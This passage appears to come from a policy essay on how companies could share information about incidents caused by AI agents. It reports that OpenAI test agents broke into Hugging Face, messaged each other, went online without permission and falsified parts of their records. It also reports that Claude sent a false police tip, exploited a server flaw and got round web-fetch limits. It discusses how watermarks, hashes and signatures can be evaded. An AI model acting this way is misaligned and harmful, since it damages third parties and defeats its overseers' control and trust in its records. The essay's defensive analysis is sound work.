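If Hugging Face had the server name and the storage account by 16 July, it could have sent them to other companies, and OpenAI could have searched its records and recognised its own server that day. This would have been too late to prevent the break-in, but it might have limited what followed. On 19 July, agents in another test regained control of OpenAI's software service, using material that earlier agents had left behind.

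Warnings also failed to reach the right people within OpenAI. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent exchanging messages with other agents, and some agents going online without permission. The staff who responded to the June alert also found the messages, but the leaders in charge of incident response did not realise what the messages meant. OpenAI acknowledges that some of these early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

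Most of this timeline relies on OpenAI's own account. METR's team spent six days at the company studying the agents' behaviour, but did not check how OpenAI had handled the incident. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR says the removals did not affect its conclusions except where it notes otherwise.

### A false tip to the police

On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips from the public. Claude filled in the tip form, saying it might have information about a murder, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

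Anthropic told the Philadelphia police on 7 October that Claude had sent a false homicide tip to their unsolved murder website 81 days earlier, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police hadn't known about the tip until then. They found it in the website's records, marked as spam. Nobody had forwarded it to detectives, so an ordinary spam filter had prevented most of the possible harm.

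Two days later Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Besides sending forms it should not have sent, Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data behind a fee or access code, and got around limits on the tool it used to fetch web pages. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal. It had notified every government agency involved and briefed the White House. According to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026), it also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

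A developer can take months to find an incident even when it has recorded everything its agents did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did and wrote. The search found three cases in which Claude had entered other organisations' systems without permission. It missed some relevant transcripts, and in August staff found a fourth case, which had happened in January.

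Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, or 1.9 per cent, which Claude then reviewed. It found no other case as serious as the four. The result is reassuring, but a Claude model reviewing other Claude models might overlook the same things they did.

### What a hash could have caught

The attack on Hugging Face began with a malicious dataset, which Hugging Face could have hashed to block identical copies. But agents in separate tests repeated the technique, and any change to the dataset would have given it a new hash.

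Hashes would have worked better for comparing the stolen credentials, because many credentials are long random strings that nobody can realistically guess from their hashes. Each company could have hashed the credentials in its case and sent the other only the hashes. A match would have shown that they were investigating the same attack, without either company revealing a working credential.

The police tip had no file, only text typed into a form. If ten words in a tip could each be replaced by either of two synonyms, the tip would have 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049, versions with the same meaning, each with a different SHA-256 hash. An agent can produce a new version without trying to evade detection, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. A hash list of photographs misses new images that nobody has verified, and almost everything an agent writes is new in this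 sense.

Software could look for similar wording instead of identical text, but the wording is not what makes a message harmful, since a real witness could send the same sentence as a valuable tip. Similarly, a login with a stolen password can look just like one by the account's owner. To tell the two apart, an investigator has to know who acted and whether they had permission.

Removing content does little once an agent has acted. Deleting a false tip does not recover the time detectives spent on it, and the attack on Hugging Face had ended three days before the company announced it. The useful responses are to replace stolen credentials, repair the software and switch off the agents. Hugging Face could do the first two, but only OpenAI could switch off the agents. OpenAI stopped the tests on 20 July, and by 25 July it had stopped all use and training of the research model behind most of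 the attack.

### What companies could share instead

Companies that cannot exchange a useful hash can still exchange other information about an agent. The table gives examples from the July attack.

| Information | Example from July | What a recipient could do | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | The outside storage account where agents kept files | Suspend the account and preserve its contents | Until the agents switch to another account |
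| Addresses | The name of OpenAI's server | Search its logs for the same name | Until the agents use another route |
| Exploited weaknesses | A flaw in the software service | Install a repair | Until everyone has repaired it |
| Model version | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model | Check its own use of the same model | Until the developer changes the model |
| Behaviour patterns | Agents leaving one another messages in a shared service | Look for similar activity in its own systems | Possibly for years |

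The agents had also used accounts on four other services. OpenAI (2026) said it was notifying the owners of affected services directly. This works when only a few services are affected, but the developer has to know which ones its agents reached. A shared channel could alert services the developer has missed.

Outside companies, including the victim, usually can't tell which model is behind an attack. When Hugging Face announced the break-in, it did not know whether the attacker had used a commercial model or an open-weight one. Only the model's developer or whoever is running the agents can reliably supply the model version.

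Developers already publish some behaviour patterns. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) gives a code name to each group that abuses the company's models and describes how the group works and how much AI helps it. Other companies can use these descriptions to guide an investigation, but their software cannot match them automatically the way it matches hashes.

Verifying an agent's actions also takes much longer than verifying a photograph. METR published its findings 44 days after the break-in ended. It relied heavily on AI to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and in about 7 per cent of those it assessed, agents had falsified part of the record. METR has called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents, which could take weeks or months, and for narrower reports to establish the basic facts sooner (The Decoder's *After Hugging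 Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

It makes sense to share checkable facts before trying to explain the attack. On 21 July, OpenAI said that the agents were trying to obtain the test's solutions, whereas METR later concluded that they mainly wanted to understand the scoring. A company that had received the server name on 16 July could have searched its logs without knowing what the agents wanted.

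### How Lantern works

Lantern, the Tech Coalition's programme for sharing signals about child sexual exploitation, has passed this kind of information between companies since 2023. When a member finds an offender on its service, it acts there and then uploads details that may help other members find the same person. By the end of 2025, 31 companies had enrolled, including three financial institutions.

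Members shared 983,602 signals in 2025, according to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*. About 58 per cent were web addresses and 38 per cent were hashes. Most of the rest were keywords and AI prompts, and fewer than 1 per cent were account details.

Account details can expose suspicious activity even when there is no image to match. In one case, Meta shared signals about people who were apparently arranging to pay for the abuse of children. Block, which runs the payment service Cash App, used those signals to find 18 accounts linked to suspected sales or purchases of abuse material. Payment records alone probably would not have shown what the customers were buying.

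The table compares shared signals with the action that recipients reported. The 2024 figures in the last three rows come from the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*, and the other 2024 figures come from its *Lantern 2024 Transparency Report*.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Signals shared | Nearly 300,000 | 983,602 |
| Accounts acted against | 102,082 | 31,504 |
| Web addresses blocked or removed | 135,077 | 27,646 |
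| Pictures, videos and other items removed | 7,048 | 17,778 |

Members shared more than three times as many signals in 2025 but took action against 69 per cent fewer accounts. This does not prove that the signals had become less useful, because reporting is voluntary and companies have changed how they count results. But the Tech Coalition wants members to share more recent signals, since companies have often dealt with older activity by the time they hear of it. It also wants members to share several details about each offender, which would improve the chance of a match.

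Lantern's main safeguard is that a person must check a signal before uploading it, and each recipient must investigate and find a breach of its own rules before acting. Lantern does not support automatic enforcement. Companies must pass a vetting process to join, then complete training and a compliance review every year.

A company in Lantern can withdraw only the signals it uploaded, so members depend on one another to correct mistakes, as they do in GIFCT's database. Members withdrew 44,210 signals in 2025, but that figure includes signals whose retention period had ended. BSR, a consultancy that assessed Lantern's effect on human rights, recommended quality checks and suggested that the Tech Coalition look into outside audits and access for researchers.

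Investigating before every action might be too slow when an agent can attack another company within hours. The rule could be looser for steps that are easy to reverse. If a company receives a credible warning that agents have stolen a password, it can force a password reset immediately and investigate afterwards. If the warning is wrong, the account's owner loses a few minutes. Closing the account is more serious and should still wait for a person to review the evidence.

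### Meta's list of "nudify" sites

Lantern already covers one type of harmful AI service, nudify apps and sites. Meta began sharing their web addresses through Lantern at the end of March 2025. By June it had supplied more than 3,800, according to Meta's *Taking Action Against ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2025).

Lantern's members shared 5,641 signals about AI-generated abuse material and related services in 2025, up from 327 the year before. All were web addresses supplied by social media companies, and they most often led to undressing services. Even if a service's operator never releases its model, other platforms can use the address to refuse the service's advertisements and block links to the site.

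The operators respond by registering new domain names. Meta therefore also looks for copies of known advertisements and for groups of accounts that work together to place them. It found four such groups in the first months of 2025 and filed a lawsuit in Hong Kong against the company behind the CrushAI apps. These methods take more work than blocking a domain name, but they can still succeed after the domain name changes.

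No company that offers AI products contributed AI-related signals in 2025, and the Tech Coalition planned to recruit some in 2026. These companies could add information that social networks lack, such as the prompts people use or the accounts they use to access a model.

### How security teams exchange clues

Cybersecurity companies have for many years exchanged similar information, called "indicators of compromise", such as the network address an attack came from, a domain name, the hash of a malicious program, or a change the attacker made to a computer. STIX, a common format for describing these indicators, and TAXII, a standard way of sending them, let one company's software pass an indicator to another's. The recipient can then block an address within minutes.

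Banking, health care, electricity and other industries run information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs). A bank that finds an attack can send the details to its industry's centre, which passes them to other banks, removing the victim's name if necessary. Lantern is similar, but it requires more human review because a mistaken signal could link an innocent person to child abuse.

In 2013 the security researcher David Bianco ranked indicators of an attack by how much trouble blocking them causes the attacker. File hashes are the easiest for an attacker to replace, network addresses and domain names are somewhat harder, tools are harder still, and the attacker's usual methods are the hardest. By this ranking, sharing hashes is the weakest way to stop an attacker who can adapt.

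AI agents may reduce the value of the higher indicators too. A human attacker might need weeks to rewrite a tool, but a capable agent could do it much faster. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked from many short-lived computing environments, so a list of their addresses would soon have been out of date. Fixing the flaw they exploited would have been useful for longer, because a fix works against any attacker who tries to exploit the same flaw.

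Security teams also usually assume that the attacker is hostile and will ignore a complaint. In July the attack came from a company that wanted to stop it and was able to. The most useful message in such incidents may simply be a list of addresses and times, sent to AI developers to ask whether the agents are theirs. Each developer would need a contact point that staff monitor day and night.

### Watermarks and labels for generated content

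Provenance labels could help answer the same question for text and pictures by recording where they came from. The best-known system, Content Credentials, attaches a signed record to a file. For an AI-generated picture, the record can name the tool that made it and include a cryptographic hash of the picture's contents. If somebody alters the picture or attaches the record to a different one, the hash no longer matches and software can warn the viewer.

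But anyone can strip the label. A screenshot makes a new file without it, and many websites discard such labels when users upload pictures. A missing label doesn't prove that a picture is authentic or AI-made, because most ordinary photographs have no label either.

A watermark is harder to strip because it is part of the content. One method for text, published by Kirchenbauer and colleagues in 2023, uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words before the model chooses each word. The division changes every time, and the model slightly prefers green words. A reader notices nothing, but someone with the key can count them. If half the vocabulary is green and a text has n words, of which G are green, the test is:

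z = (G − n/2) / (√n/2)

The score z measures how far the count is from what chance would produce. In an unmarked text of 200 words, about 100 would be green, give or take 7. If 140 are green, z is 5.7, and the chance of an unmarked text scoring that high is less than one in 50 million.

If somebody rewrites half the words, about 70 of the remaining 100 would still be green, along with about 50 of the new ones, for a total of 120. An unmarked text has at least that many about 0.3 per cent of the time, so a website that flagged every text with 120 or more would wrongly flag about 3,000 of every million messages from real people. Short texts are hard to classify even when nobody rewrites them. A 60-word tip in which 70 per cent of the words are green would have 42 green words, and about one in 700 unmarked tips of that length would have at least as many.

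People who run an open-weight model on their own computer can often turn off its watermark. A watermark also shows only that a particular model probably wrote a text, not whether the text is false or harmful. Commands and passwords are hard to watermark because changing them to include a hidden pattern would usually stop them from working.

For actions, an operator can instead sign the requests its agent sends to websites. OpenAI introduced such signatures for ChatGPT's agent in 2025. If Claude's tip had carried one, the Philadelphia website could have labelled it as coming from an AI or refused it. Signatures work only for agents that use their operator's normal connection. In July, one agent reached Hugging Face through someone else's server, so a signature added on OpenAI's usual connection would not have identified it.

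### Where developers have to report

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents. Companies and researchers have also set up voluntary channels for reporting them.

| Channel | Who receives the report | Deadline | What other companies get | Duty to stop or remove anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat | Nothing directly | None |
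| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The state government | 72 hours | Nothing directly | None attached to the report |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | Nothing automatically | The Commission can order the developer to restrict or withdraw a model |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The national market surveillance authority | Usually 15 days, less for the gravest cases | Nothing automatically | The provider must investigate and correct the fault, and the authority can order a withdrawal |
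| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | None | Members get details of threats and weaknesses | None |
| Public incident databases | Anyone | None | A description of the incident | None |

SB 53 has applied since January 2026. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, developers must send urgent reports to law enforcement and all others to the Office of Emergency Services. The office may share reports with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but the law does not mention sharing them with other AI developers or with companies that an agent might attack next. From January 2027, the office must also report to the legislature every year, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. These annual reports can help lawmakers but will come too late to block an attack.

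The law also covers only very serious events. These include a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

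The break-in at Hugging Face did not kill or injure anyone. But agents falsified some of their own records, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception, so lawyers could argue either way about whether OpenAI had to report the break-in. The false police tip falls well below the threshold, so no SB 53 deadline applied to it.

New York's 72-hour reporting deadline will run from when a developer determines that an incident has happened, and California's 15-day deadline runs from the incident's discovery. Like the removal times that hosts publish, these periods leave out the time before anyone notices. If a reportable incident happened on 18 July and the developer discovered it on 1 October, a report to California on 16 October, 90 days after the incident, would be on time.

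The EU's rules for general-purpose models require developers to report possible corrective measures along with the incident. A voluntary code of practice suggests a first report within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and within two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, also set a two-day limit for infrastructure disruptions and allow ten days after a death. An EU authority can order a withdrawal, so these are the only reports in the table that can lead directly to a legally binding instruction to stop. But it would go to the company responsible for the system, and other companies would not learn from it which accounts or addresses to block.

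The Frontier Model Forum comes closest to an ISAC for AI developers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In 2025 its members agreed to exchange information about weaknesses in their models, threats, and abilities that cause concern. A developer could use this exchange to warn rivals that agents had found a way out of a common testing setup, but police departments and small websites don't receive any of the information directly.

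The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a wider centre, an AI-ISAC led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share information about AI-related threats with companies that run critical infrastructure. Its usefulness to a hospital or power company during an attack would depend on whether it sent them network addresses to block and software fixes, or only general warnings.

Public databases such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor collect reports, mostly from the news, so that researchers can look for patterns. The OECD's *Meta Sues Developer of AI 'Nudify' App for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfakes* (2025), an entry in the monitor, has an AI-generated summary and explains why the case counts as an incident and not just a hazard. The entry could help a regulator decide which harms need attention, but a security team would still need the web addresses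 that Meta shared through Lantern.

In July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face within about a day of the alert that led to the discovery, sooner than any of these laws would have required. Direct contact worked because OpenAI found credentials that showed whom to call. A small company that found an unfamiliar agent in its systems would have no such clue, and reporting the agent to a state office might not help the company learn whom to contact.

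### Objections to sharing

Many companies would resist sharing incident details because the information is confidential. An account name can identify a person, and a record of an attack can reveal private files or how a developer trains its models. Victims may also want to stay anonymous. Anthropic did not name the affected organisations in its October report, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

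Confidentiality is a good reason not to publish everything, but it need not prevent private warnings. A developer can tell a victim exactly what happened, give other companies only the addresses and the software flaw, and publish a summary without names. Lantern's members already exchange sensitive account details under a legal agreement, with limits on who can see them and how long they are kept.

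Developers might also look less hard for incidents if every discovery led to bad publicity. METR admits that when it wrote about OpenAI, it knew a harsh report could discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. A law could reduce the problem by treating companies more leniently when they report an incident promptly than when they conceal it. It should not excuse the incident itself, or companies would have less reason to prevent future incidents.

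Competition law is another concern, because the companies that would share this information are rivals. They could break the law if they used the meetings to discuss prices or delay new models. It could also be illegal if they all agreed to refuse a particular customer. Lantern reduces this risk by letting each company decide what to do with a signal, and an exchange for agent incidents could do the same.

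American competition authorities said in 2014 that properly designed exchanges of cyber-threat information were unlikely to cause antitrust problems. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 added specific legal protection, but Congress let the law lapse in autumn 2025 before reviving it for a short period. The law's definitions also may not cover an agent that sends false forms without attacking a computer. Companies would share warnings about such agents more readily if lawmakers stated plainly that they are allowed to.

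Attackers could also use a warning to learn how to repeat an incident. A detailed account of a software flaw is dangerous while other organisations are still using the faulty version, so security researchers usually tell the software's maker first and publish the details once a fix is available. OpenAI took the first of these steps on 6 July, when it reported the flaw its agents had found.

Keeping a flaw secret protects people only if attackers cannot find it themselves, and OpenAI's agents had found several without help. Two days after OpenAI reported the first flaw, agents were using another to reach the internet. When agents can find flaws this quickly, withholding a warning from other companies may leave them exposed without delaying an attacker for long.
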